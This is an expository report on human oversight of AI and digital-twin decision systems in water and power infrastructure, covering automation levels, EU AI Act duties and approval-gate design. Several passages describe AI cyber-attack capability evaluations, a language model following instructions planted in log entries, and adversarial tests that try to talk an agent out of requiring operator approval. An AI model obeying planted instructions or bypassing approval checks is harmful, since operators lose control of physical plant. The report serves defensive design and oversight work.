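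A short circuit on a power line can raise the current to many times its normal value, destroying equipment and endangering people nearby before an operator has read the alarm. A protective relay therefore measures the current and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second. D is very large. F is usually small, because grid companies plan for the loss of any one line, and the relay's direct measurement makes p high. Power companies automated this decision long before anyone built a digital twin. Engineers still make choices in advance, when they set the current and the delay at which the relay operates.

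### If the attack runs at machine speed

Operators had time to check partly because human attackers were slow. In Ukraine, security staff had more than six months to notice the intruders. If software can carry out the same intrusion in hours, most of that time disappears. Software can also attack many sites at once. The attackers in Poland hit roughly 30 sites in one day. If 30 sites each produced a proposal and one operator spent five minutes on each, the last site would wait two and a half hours for a decision. An attacker could also choose the hour when the fewest people are on duty.

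In this argument, the alternative to the operator is a system like BALLAST, which would test each countermeasure in the twin first, rather than a crude rule that stops the pump at every alarm. If such a system chose as well as a person and took seconds, human approval would add only delay.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of the best evidence on how quickly the attacking side is improving. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete alone, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which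 means the length grows almost sixfold in a year instead of almost threefold.

Two newer models then exceeded the faster trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that AISI rates at eight hours or more, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five. Both worked under a limit on how much text they could process, which AISI sets low so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the institute as saying that the best models of two years earlier "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

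AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the second range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

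These results show that models can do more of an attacker's work, but not how fast an attack on a real utility would go. Task lengths are measured in hours of human expert time, so an eight-hour task might take a model twenty minutes or two days. The ranges are small networks without defenders, and the model starts with access. AISI cautions that its results don't show how these abilities carry over to defended, real-world systems. Its estimates for long tasks are also based on only six tasks, with few timings of human experts. Still, it would be unwise to design a control room on the assumption that attackers will continue to need six months.

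The best reply is that an operator can give approval in advance. For example, the operator might authorise the software to close the pump controller's remote connection for up to 30 minutes whenever it detects an unexplained login, provided the local panel keeps working. The software can then react within a second, even at three in the morning. The time limit keeps F small even if the alarm is false or an attacker has provoked it. Engineers do something similar when they set a relay.

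An operator who approves an action in advance decides without knowing the circumstances of the particular incident. The software then acts by itself while a person at most watches, so the human is on the loop for those actions, even if the project's brochure uses another term. This may be acceptable for closing a connection that anyone can reopen. It is less suitable for stopping a pump, because advance approval would reproduce the automatic shutdown that an attacker can provoke.

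The speed objection is also weaker for the physical plant than for the computers that control it. A faster attacker can reach the pump controller sooner, but the tank still takes four hours to overflow. The operator has less time to notice the intrusion but keeps most of the time to decide what to do about the water. A substation has no such delay, because customers lose power as soon as the breakers open. The most useful automatic defences there cut off the attacker's access before that happens.

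### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed binding rules on human oversight of this kind of software. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which the Act lists in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, the annex's entry on critical infrastructure covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry doesn't mention ports.

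Article 14 requires providers (the companies that supply the systems) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers can stay aware of it, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on.

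Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action of an infrastructure system beforehand, so a water utility could comply with a system that acts by itself if it is supervised by someone who can stop it in time. Requiring approval before each action would also meet the duty, but it is stricter than the article requires. The article does set such a rule for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The organisation using that AI may not act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

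The "safe state" also needs some thought, because the software and the pump can stop separately. During a leak, the tank is safer if the pump keeps running after the software halts.

### Does a threat twin count as a safety component?

The duties apply only if the twin is a safety component, and security software often isn't one. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function. Under the recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components". It gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a system that may qualify. A recital guides how a law is interpreted but doesn't create duties by itself.

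The word "solely" limits the exclusion. A tool that watches network traffic and warns the security centre falls within it. A twin that combines the same warnings with tank levels and recommends slowing the pump to keep a hospital supplied with water probably falls outside it, because the twin also has a physical safety purpose.

That alone doesn't make the twin a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The provider determines the intended purpose, so the wording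 of a product description can affect which duties apply.

The European Commission is drafting guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. In its examples, a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures, is high-risk. A system that warns a grid control centre of an impending outage so that the operator can switch loads is not, because the warning is only one of several precautions and the system doesn't act by itself. A system that finds anomalies for a human operator to check is also not high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, reports that the draft treats "monitoring and detecting situations which may directly lead to physical harm" as a safety function, but excludes systems that merely support or inform.

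A threat twin could fit either description. If the final version keeps the examples, having a human in the loop might help a supplier argue that its system isn't high-risk, which would free it from the legal duty to make human oversight effective. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, so a cautious supplier would build the oversight anyway.

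### When the duties begin, and which other laws apply

Article 14 is law, but its duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, including those for critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety laws, such as lifts.

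Systems already on the market or in service before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Developers revise a twin whenever the plant changes, so suppliers and regulators may disagree about which revisions count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, and this deadline could apply to municipal water services.

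Two EU directives already impose duties on many operators through national law. The NIS2 directive requires the operators it covers to manage their cyber risks, send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Their management must approve and oversee the security measures, and managers can be liable for failures. The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) directive deals with threats such as sabotage and natural disasters. It requires operators that governments designate as critical to assess their risks, take technical and organisational measures, and report serious disruptions.

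Neither directive requires a person to approve an automated response. A twin's saved forecasts and approval records could help an operator meet the reporting deadlines. If an automatic response cut off a town, the same records would help show whether the operator had managed that risk properly.

### Official advice

The guidance from CISA and its partners is not legally binding, but it carries some weight because the nine agencies behind it come from seven countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is written for the owners and operators of infrastructure, whereas Article 14 mainly regulates how suppliers design their systems. It concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents, though operators may also apply it to older kinds of automation.

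The guidance's four principles are that operators should understand AI's particular risks, consider whether each use is worthwhile, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the closing part stresses human-in-the-loop decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection.

CISA and its partners also warn against relying too much on AI. Operators may miss safety information when the AI misses it, and over time they may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. If they only approve proposals on a screen, they may no longer be able to switch to manual operation, as the Ukrainian companies did, when the system fails. A utility that adopts such a system therefore needs to have its operators keep practising manual operation.

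## Which decisions go to the operator, and when are they assessed again?

Most systems fall between a twin that only gives advice and software that acts alone. Engineers have classified the steps between them since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, published a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers every option, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports to the person afterwards.

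At the pumping station, software reads the sensors and runs the twin by itself while a person decides about the pump, so a single level of automation doesn't describe the station well. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level, from manual to fully automatic. The station would score high on acquisition and analysis and low on choice.

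### Six ways to divide a decision

The designs below all let software acquire and analyse information. They differ in who chooses the action, and in what happens if nobody answers.

| Design | Trigger | If nobody answers | Typical failure | Suitable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise only | The twin flags a problem, or the operator asks | Nothing changes | The operator overlooks the advice | Whether to send a technician to measure the tank |
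| Propose one action for approval | One simulated response passes the checks | Nothing changes | The operator approves without checking | Slowing a pump |
| Offer several simulated options | Several responses would work, each with different drawbacks | Nothing changes | Comparing them takes too long, or all share one error | Rerouting power around an overloaded line |
| Act unless vetoed | The software announces an action and starts a countdown | The software acts | The operator doesn't see the countdown | Switching to a backup communications link |
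| Act within limits approved in advance | The agreed conditions occur | The software acts, since it needs no answer | The conditions occur for a harmless reason, or an attacker creates them | Closing a remote connection for 30 minutes |
| Require two people | Someone proposes an action with severe or lasting effects | Nothing changes | The second person trusts the first, or nobody can reach them | Cutting off a district to save water for a hospital |

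When the operator doesn't answer a proposal, leaving the plant unchanged is a safe default only if the plant is already safe. If the tank's level reading is false and nobody answers, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows at 1:00 a.m. The designers therefore have to choose a default for each decision, and the software should contact a second person well before time runs out.

Approval and veto can look almost the same on a screen, but they differ when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is on the phone to the hospital, a system that needs approval waits, while a system with a veto acts. A veto therefore suits actions that would do little harm even if nobody were watching.

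Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes one person and one computer, so it doesn't cover the two-person design. This design helps most when the two people have different information. Two control-room operators looking at the same false tank level will probably make the same mistake, but someone in the security centre may know that an intruder has reached the level sensor.

When software acts within preset limits, the operator may go weeks without a decision to make. *Supervisory Control Systems*, an older publication from the National Academies Press, describes such jobs, in which people carry great responsibility, have little to do and must step in rarely and at unpredictable times. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires meaningful tasks for users at every level of automation and warns that less involvement can slow responses in an emergency. A utility could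 keep its operators involved by having them choose the limits, review each automatic action the next day and handle some routine cases themselves.

### Matching the design to the decision

The choice among these designs depends partly on whether staff can reverse the decision, how much time they have, how much harm a mistake would do, and how far they can trust the twin's forecast.

Whether an action is reversible depends on the plant as well as the command. Software can restart a pump in seconds, but restarting it during a leak wouldn't recover the water already lost. Some equipment also has to wait before it can switch again, and Mussi and colleagues note that grid operators need to know how long.

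The time available for review is the time left before the decision deadline, minus the time it takes to run the twin and reach the operator. If none is left, the utility has to approve the action in advance or do without it. A twin that predicts a problem early can give a person time to make a decision that otherwise only software could make fast enough. Mussi and colleagues describe how air traffic control supervisors redivide the airspace one or two hours before a planned military closure. If the closure comes at the last moment, controllers have minutes.

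Large potential harm is a reason to involve a second person, unless waiting would do more harm. How much the operator should trust the twin depends on the question. The same twin may forecast tank levels to within a few centimetres but be poor at estimating how long the hospital's reserve will last, so a single confidence score for the whole twin would mislead the operator.

At the pumping station, closing the remote connection is easy to undo and barely depends on the twin, so software can do it within preset limits. Slowing the pump takes hours to have a serious effect and depends on a forecast, so one operator should approve it. Cutting off a district harms thousands of people at once, and staff have hours to consider it, so two people should agree to it first.

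The hardest decisions are urgent, harmful if wrong and slow to reverse, such as whether to disconnect a large transformer that seems to be overheating. An operator can't review the decision properly in a few seconds, and software may not have enough evidence to act alone. Engineers have to deal with these cases before an incident, for example by installing a protective device that measures the temperature directly, or a spare transformer that makes a mistaken disconnection less harmful.

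### Power grids, railways and air traffic

AI4REALNET, a research project with EU and Swiss funding, tries to apply one framework to three kinds of network. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe its three modes:

- Under full human control, the AI gathers information, directs the operator's attention and may suggest actions, but the operator carries out every action.
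- In joint decision-making, the AI and the operator can each observe, decide and act. They have to keep each other informed, or the operator might slow a pump while the software speeds it up.
- Under full AI control, the operator combines simple automatic functions, each of which runs by itself. If something fails, the system must fall back to a lower level of automation, where the operator can control the equipment in detail.

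The framework has no fixed rule for choosing a mode. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the situation and on what the people and machines can do, so designers must reconsider it for each field and sometimes for each scenario.

GridOptions is one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission grid's control room. It checks for line overloads up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans to prevent them, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. It uses evaluative AI, an approach that gives people evidence for and against a range of options. This is meant to reduce both excessive trust and excessive distrust, which are more likely when people can only accept or reject a single recommendation.

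GridOptions works only under full human control. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it to prove reliable, robust and explainable before anyone considers giving it more autonomy. They suggest letting operators enter their own plans for comparison, and alerting them when the tool recommends an action they haven't seen before. The tool still needs a measure of its own uncertainty. The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no test of whether operators decide better with it. GridOptions deals with ordinary congestion, where nobody is trying to deceive the operator. If an intruder falsified the measurements, all of the tool's plans could be wrong at once.

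In another approach, the software runs the network and calls the operator when it needs help. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, designed an agent that sends an alarm ahead of time when it has low confidence in the action it proposes. They model the operator's attention as a budget, and each alarm uses part of it. They then held a competition in which software agents had to run a power network well and send relevant alarms.

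An operator can investigate only a limited number of alarms, so the software should raise them only when a person's check could change the outcome. If an operator can investigate three alarms properly in an evening, a fourth will get a hurried look. This limit is built into the model and isn't based on observations of real operators. Alarms triggered by low confidence also miss the errors that the software makes with high confidence, so low confidence can't be the only reason for a person to check.

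### When an approval goes out of date

An operator approves a particular action, for a plant in a particular state, on the evidence available at the time. Any of these can change between the approval and the action, or while a longer action is under way. An approval is out of date if:

- the last time to decide has passed, or the twin's forecast has run out
- the plant has moved outside the range in which the action was the best choice
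- new evidence favours a different explanation, for example because a technician has measured the tank
- someone else has acted in the meantime, such as a contractor who has restarted the second pump
- the command differs from the one the operator approved
- the twin has failed a check against the plant's data.

The simplest safeguard is to have software make the approval expire after a fixed time. But a fifteen-minute limit is too long if a pipe bursts after one minute, and needlessly short if nothing changes all night.

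Engineers can set better limits by working out how much the plant would have to change before another response became preferable. In the tank example, slowing the pump from 120 to 80 cubic metres an hour had the best worst case, but that assumed the town was drawing 80 cubic metres of water an hour.

Call the town's demand d. If the level reading is false, the tank has room for another 160 cubic metres, and leaving the pump alone makes it overflow after 160 / (120 − d) hours. If there is a leak, the tank has 200 cubic metres to spare above its minimum, and slowing the pump uses them up after 200 / (d − 40) hours. The two times are equal when

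160 / (120 − d) = 200 / (d − 40)

which gives a demand of about 84 cubic metres an hour. Above that, leaving the pump alone has the better worst case. The approval to slow the pump should therefore lapse as soon as demand passes 84, even if the operator gave it only two minutes earlier.

The decision was close, because a flow meter with a typical error of 5% could read 80 cubic metres an hour when the true demand is 84. The twin can therefore barely separate the two responses, and the operator should see this before approving either. If the limit had been 150, the same approval could safely have lasted much longer.

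An approval shouldn't lapse at every small change. If each new reading cancelled it, the operator would have to approve the same action every few seconds and would soon stop reading the proposals.

### When to simulate again

Another simulation is worth running if its result could change the decision and will arrive in time. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, September 2026) measured how long one such process takes. The study simulated four robot lines that sort surgical instruments in a hospital's sterilisation department, rather than infrastructure.

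In one system, an operator types a request in ordinary language, such as a new target for one line. A language model translates the request into structured requirements, and the software produces three candidate strategies. A digital twin simulates them, and the software removes any that break a required limit. The operator then accepts, revises or cancels the recommended strategy. The researchers played the operator themselves in 30 prepared test cases, with no physical robots.

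Across eight simulation records, running the simulation and collecting the evidence took 164 seconds on average, excluding the simulator's start-up. Runs that led to a recommendation averaged 128 seconds, and runs that led to a rejection for low output averaged 124. The two runs with incomplete evidence averaged 277 seconds and gave no usable answer. The whole process, from request to final record, averaged about ten minutes, excluding the time a person would need to read and consider the result.

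A water utility shouldn't copy these times, because a tank is much simpler to simulate than a robot arm handling instruments. But the runs that failed to settle the question took longest, so a utility that allows only enough time for a successful run may not have an answer by the deadline.

The operator at the station must decide about the overflow by 12:20 a.m. If a simulation may take five minutes and the operator needs another ten to check the result, a run that starts after 12:05 is too late. From then on, the operator has to use the best result already available or the agreed default.

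A narrower simulation can save time. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that a twin for training and testing AI air traffic controllers runs about 10 times faster than real time for a full control centre, 50 times faster for a single sector and up to 200 times faster for the simplest scenarios. At those speeds, simulating an hour of traffic would take about six minutes, 72 seconds or as little as 18 seconds. An operator in a hurry could simulate only the sector where something has changed, but might miss effects on neighbouring sectors. Software can also prepare for likely changes. For instance, while the operator reviews the pump proposal, the twin could run the same responses with the town's morning demand.

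A new simulation won't correct a misunderstanding of the request. In one of Ko and Lin's cases, the operator wanted instruments other than scissors to get priority on a line. The language model turned this into "first come, first served", and the twin simulated that rule and reported no deviation from it. The software eventually rejected the strategy, but only because its output was too low. If the output had been high enough, the software could have recommended a strategy the operator hadn't asked for.

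All 12 outputs that Ko and Lin checked for format passed, but 13 of 27 cases failed a check of their meaning. Some of the prepared cases were deliberately difficult, so these numbers don't measure the error rate in everyday use. Still, the results suggest that the review screen should show the operator's original words next to the exact command that the twin simulated.

Of the 28 cases that tested the workflow, 18 ended as they should have, including correct rejections. The system completed only three of ten requests for a new strategy without manual correction. All four results that reached the final human review passed it, but two shared the same simulation, and the reviewers were the people who had built the system. The study therefore gives useful timings and examples of errors, but little evidence about how an independent operator would perform.

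### Comparing the forecast with what happened

Once the operator approves an action, the software should save the twin's forecast, along with the expected time and size of the effect. Staff can then check three things in turn. A flow meter shows within seconds whether the pump has slowed to 80 cubic metres an hour. The tank level shows more slowly whether the water is responding as the twin predicted. It may take hours to find out whether the hospital keeps its supply, and the action can still fail at this purpose after passing the first two checks.

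A comparison made too early cannot show which explanation is correct. After the pump slows, a leak should make the level fall by 0.4 metres an hour, while a stuck sensor would keep showing 3.0 metres. After five minutes, the predicted readings differ by only 0.03 metres, less than the sensor's usual noise of 0.05 metres. After half an hour they differ by 0.2 metres, four times the noise, so one reading is enough to tell the explanations apart. The twin can calculate this waiting time before the operator approves the action, and the software can schedule the check.

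The check also requires a forecast of what would have happened without the action. Suppose the tank level recovers after the operator slows the pump. If the twin predicted the same recovery with the pump speed unchanged, perhaps because the town uses less water at night, the recovery isn't evidence that the action worked. If an attacker may control the level sensor, staff need to compare the forecast with readings from a different instrument.

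An action can also cut off the evidence that led to it. After the software closes the remote connection, suspicious commands stop arriving over it. The attack could have ended, or the intruder could have switched to a route that nobody is watching. The estimated probability of an attack shouldn't fall just because the commands have stopped arriving over a closed connection.

### When to stop or reverse an action

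The operator should decide what counts as failure before the action starts, while there is time to think. For the slowed pump, the rule might be to return it to 120 cubic metres an hour if a reliable sensor shows the level below 2.0 metres. With a leak, the level would reach that point after two and a half hours, and the higher pumping rate would then hold it there, a metre above the minimum. The operator can approve this reversal together with the original action, so nobody has to wait for a second approval at half past eleven.

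Stopping an action, reversing it and repairing its effects are separate tasks. If staff are closing ten valves in sequence and something goes wrong after the fourth, they can stop, but the network is now in a state they may never have simulated. Reopening the four valves might send a pressure surge through the pipes. Unless the plant is in immediate danger, staff should run the reversal in the twin first, as they would a new action.

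The threshold for reversing an action also needs to be some distance from the threshold for starting it. If software slowed the pump at 3.0 metres and sped it up again at 2.95, ordinary sensor noise could make the pump change speed repeatedly.

### When the twin approves instead of a person

The designs described so far use the twin to inform a person, but *BALLAST* uses it to decide whether an automatic countermeasure may go ahead. The countermeasure is a moving target defence, which keeps changing the network addresses of industrial controllers so that an intruder's map of the network soon becomes useless. A badly timed address change can delay a command to a valve or pump and disturb the plant.

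Software trained by trial and error proposes when and how to change the addresses. The twin forecasts tank levels and water acidity for the next ten seconds. A safety check adds a margin for forecast errors and rejects the change if the result comes too close to an alarm limit. After a rejection, the addresses stay as they are until the next attempt. In training, the check rejected about 10% of proposals once the software had settled on a strategy.

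The system makes about 22 changes an hour, or more than 500 a day. An operator who had to approve each one would learn nothing and probably stop looking. Going from a decision to new addresses took about 22 milliseconds on a workstation, whereas Ko and Lin measured minutes. Their twin simulates entire production lines, though, while this one forecasts a few numbers over ten seconds.

The developers tested the system on an emulated network connected to a simulator of SWaT, a research plant for water treatment. In 50 runs of 30 minutes, the tank levels and acidity never left their limits for two consecutive seconds. With RL-MTD, a similar learning system without a twin, they did in 5 of 50 runs. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5.6% of the time, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

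The risk could also still be considerable after 50 runs without a violation. The developers calculate an upper limit of 5.8% on the violation rate, because a system with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing 50 runs without one. A day has 48 half-hours, so the test can't rule out two or three violations a day.

*BALLAST* cut the share of an intruder's scanning probes that reached a live address from 99.5% to 14.8%. RL-MTD did slightly better, at 12.4%, because nothing restricted its changes, but it lost 5.9% of network packets, compared with 0.08% for *BALLAST*.

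When the developers switched off the safety check, violations rose from zero to eight. This shows that some check is necessary, but not that it has to be a digital twin. The disturbance from an address change lasts only tens of milliseconds, while a tank level takes minutes to move, so a simple rule that allowed changes only when the plant was well within its limits might work just as well. The developers acknowledge that they didn't test such a rule.

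The check also depends on an accurate twin. When the developers made the twin's pump 10% less efficient than the simulated one, they recorded one violation in 50 runs. With several such errors combined, they recorded five, as many as RL-MTD had without any twin. Beyond about 15% drift, the check starts to approve unsafe changes as well as reject safe ones. As the twin becomes less accurate, the check also blocks more changes, and the share of suspicious probes that the system detects falls from 94% to 78%. The plant may therefore appear to be under little threat while its defences weaken.

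For this reason, the system has a second, simpler check that compares the change in a tank's volume with the water flowing in and out. If the twin matches the sensors but the volume change doesn't match the flows, someone may have falsified the readings. If the twin suddenly departs from the sensors while the volume change does match the flows, the twin is probably wrong. In either case, the system freezes the addresses and alerts the operator. In trials where an attacker had corrupted 10% of the twin's training data, the twin approved a harmful change 12.1% of the time with these defences and 78.5% without them.

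The developers propose 14 days of shadow operation at a new plant, followed by a cautious phase in which the system restores fixed addresses and alerts the operator after any violation. This rollback is simple because the plant has already run safely with fixed addresses, whereas a town that has lost its water has no such setting to return to. Nobody has yet tried the system on industrial hardware, and the developers warn that some commercial network switches may be too slow for it.

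Certification by a twin can reasonably replace an operator's approval for frequent, reversible actions whose effects are brief and easy to compare with fixed limits. People still have to choose those limits, and the twin can't supply evidence from outside its model. Certification also covers only the action the twin examines. *BALLAST* doesn't inspect the commands themselves, so an intruder who already knows a controller's real address can still send it a harmful one.

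A short forecast can also make a harmful action look safe. If the tank is leaking and the software stops the pump, the level falls by about 3 millimetres in ten seconds. A twin that simulated only those ten seconds would certify the action as safe, although the tank would reach its minimum in 1 hour 40 minutes. Even a longer forecast couldn't determine whether a flooded field is preferable to a hospital without water. Ko and Lin's arrangement is more suitable for actions like this, because the simulation can rule out a response but a person has to choose among those that remain.

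## How does software enforce the operator's approval?

An approval gate protects the plant only if nothing can get around it, and a language model makes that harder to guarantee. A developer can instruct the model to get the operator's approval before it acts, but the model may misinterpret that instruction or follow one that an attacker has planted in a log entry. It is safer to give the model no power to act. The model then only writes a request, and separate, conventional software decides whether to carry it out.

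Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, describe a system that works this way. It runs on a digital twin of Greece's transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity across the country. An operator types a question in ordinary language, and a language model works out which of the twin's tools could answer it. Between the model and the twin is a layer of software that enforces four rules:

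- Only tools on a list of permitted tools can run.
- No request can take more than a fixed number of steps, five by default.
- No tool with side effects can run until the operator approves it.
- Every number in the results must come from the twin's output or from the checked details of the request.

The language model is there for convenience. Mylonas and colleagues count five to eight separate actions to get a result from the control room's dashboard, such as opening a panel, choosing a data source and entering a date. The assistant needs one typed question. (They counted the actions but didn't time anyone doing them.)

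### Why the model does no arithmetic

The twin uses a power flow solver to calculate how heavily a line is loaded. The solver starts with a guess at the voltage of every bus, a junction where lines, generators and consumers connect. It calculates the difference between the power arriving at each bus and the power leaving it, adjusts the voltages to shrink that difference, and repeats until the difference is close to zero. The same inputs always give the same result, so an engineer can check it by running the calculation again. If the voltages never settle, the solver reports a failure.

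A language model can write that a line is at 87% of its limit without any calculation, and a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether the figure was calculated. Mylonas and colleagues therefore use the model only to choose a tool, fill in its arguments (such as the line and the hour) and explain the result. Solvers and other conventional programs compute all the numbers.

This division fits the official advice. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because they aren't reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information.

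### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an operator asks what would happen at 6 p.m. if lines 12 and 15 were both out of service. The language model must reply in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, with either a request to run a tool or a final answer. The software parses the reply, splitting it into labelled parts such as the tool's name and the hour. It treats these parts as data and never runs them as code. If it can't parse the reply, the operator gets a standard error message.

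The software then checks whether the tool's name is on a list of nine permitted tools: two that find and retrieve measurements, two that read notifications, one that describes the network, two that run simulations and two that start forecasts. If the name is not on the list, the software rejects the request, even if the server has a tool with that name.

Next, the software checks the arguments. It rejects a request for 31 February or for a data table that doesn't exist. It also ignores exact repeats, so the model can't run the same simulation twice for one question.

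The list of tools also records which ones have side effects, so this classification doesn't depend on the model. A tool has side effects if it can change the system's stored data, send notifications or start another process. Three of the nine do: the two forecasting tools and the contingency simulation, which removes lines from the network model and recalculates the flows to check whether the remaining lines would be overloaded. A simulation of the network as it stands in a given hour needs no approval, because the assistant runs it without saving the result.

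Answering the question about lines 12 and 15 requires a contingency simulation, so the software holds the request and shows the operator an approval prompt. The operator has to confirm on the prompt itself. A chat message saying "yes, go ahead" doesn't release the request, and neither does one claiming to come from a supervisor.

Once the operator approves, the solver runs. The software reduces the output to a short summary, which includes the lines under the most strain and the number of buses whose voltage is outside 95% to 105% of normal. For requests that need no approval, the model receives this summary and can request another tool or write its answer. After five steps, the software makes the model answer with the information it has.

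### A token that works once

When the software holds a request, it creates an approval token, a code tied to one particular action. The token is valid only for the same user, session, tool and arguments as the original request. At the pumping station, a token for slowing the pump to 80 cubic metres an hour wouldn't let anyone slow it to 60, and a colleague at another desk couldn't use it. The token expires after 300 seconds by default.

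The operator's approval uses up the token. Mylonas and colleagues check that the token is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible operation, in a store that all the server's processes share. If the operator double-clicks and two approvals arrive a few milliseconds apart, only one can succeed. If the program instead checked the token, ran the action and then marked the token as used, both approvals could pass the check before the program had marked anything.

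Some actions do harm when they happen twice. If the operator approves reducing the pump's flow by 40 cubic metres an hour and the command runs twice, the flow falls from 120 to 40 instead of 80. Single-use approval tokens prevent this, and they also prevent an attacker from reusing a token copied from a log.

The token protects against outdated approvals when the command changes and, more crudely, when too much time passes, but it does not account for changes in the grid. If a line fails two minutes after the prompt appears, the operator can still approve the proposal for another three minutes, even though it was written for the grid before the failure. This hardly matters for a simulation of a fixed hour, but a token for opening a breaker should also expire when the grid changes enough to affect the decision.

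A valid token also shows only that someone approved the action from the operator's account. Tying the token to a user can't stop an intruder who logs in as that user with a genuine password, which the intruders in Ukraine had. Mylonas and colleagues assume that an attacker can influence the typed requests, the measurements and the availability of the twin's services, but can't tamper with the layer of checks. A utility that adopts this design would have to protect that layer and the operators' accounts by other means.

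### Where the numbers on the screen come from

The software gives every value in a summary a label, such as F1 or F2, and stores the value with its variable, unit, time and the tool that produced it. When the model writes its explanation, it has to use these labels instead of numbers. For example, it might write that the most heavily loaded line is at F2, and the software replaces F2 with "98%". If the model types a number itself, even a correct one, or uses a label that doesn't exist, the software withholds the whole explanation and shows a plain summary of the results instead.

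Each answer ends with a results block listing the values it used, then a line naming the tool and its arguments. If a series of measurements has fewer than half the expected readings, the operator sees a missing-data warning instead of an answer. If the solver fails, the software reports that the assessment is unavailable, rather than counting the violations in an empty result and reporting zero, which an operator would take as good news.

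The labels guarantee where a number came from, but the model still writes the words around it. It could describe a line at 98% of its limit as having plenty of room, and the software wouldn't catch this. The labels also don't guarantee that the number answers the question. In the main test, the model chose the wrong tool or arguments in 11 of 310 runs. In five of them it retrieved a similar series, such as the solar forecast when the question was about wind. In three it simulated the neighbouring hour, in two it started from the wrong day, and in one it fetched the wrong number of notifications. All 11 answers contained genuine, correctly labelled figures, so an operator in a hurry who looks only at the number may miss the word "solar" in the label.

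### What the audit record contains

The software records every tool call, blocked request, approval and final answer. For each one it keeps the arguments, the outcome, the time taken, the summary and the full result. It also records expired and refused tokens. It logs the use of a token separately from the completion of the action, so an investigator can tell an action that failed after approval from one that nobody approved.

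CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the AI its own identity in the log, separate from those of people and machines. Without a separate identity, the log might show that the operator chose to simulate line 12 when the model chose it and the operator approved it with a click. The difference matters if the utility later has to explain a bad decision. However, the log can't show whether the operator read the proposal or how long they thought about it.

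### Testing the rules

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 test tasks in ten groups. Some are routine questions about demand or line loadings, and others contain impossible dates, ask for missing data or rely on a service that has failed. Fourteen are adversarial and contain planted instructions or attempts to talk the system out of asking for approval. None of these fourteen led to a breach of the four rules. A test program sent the requests and compared the system's replies with the audit record to see what had run.

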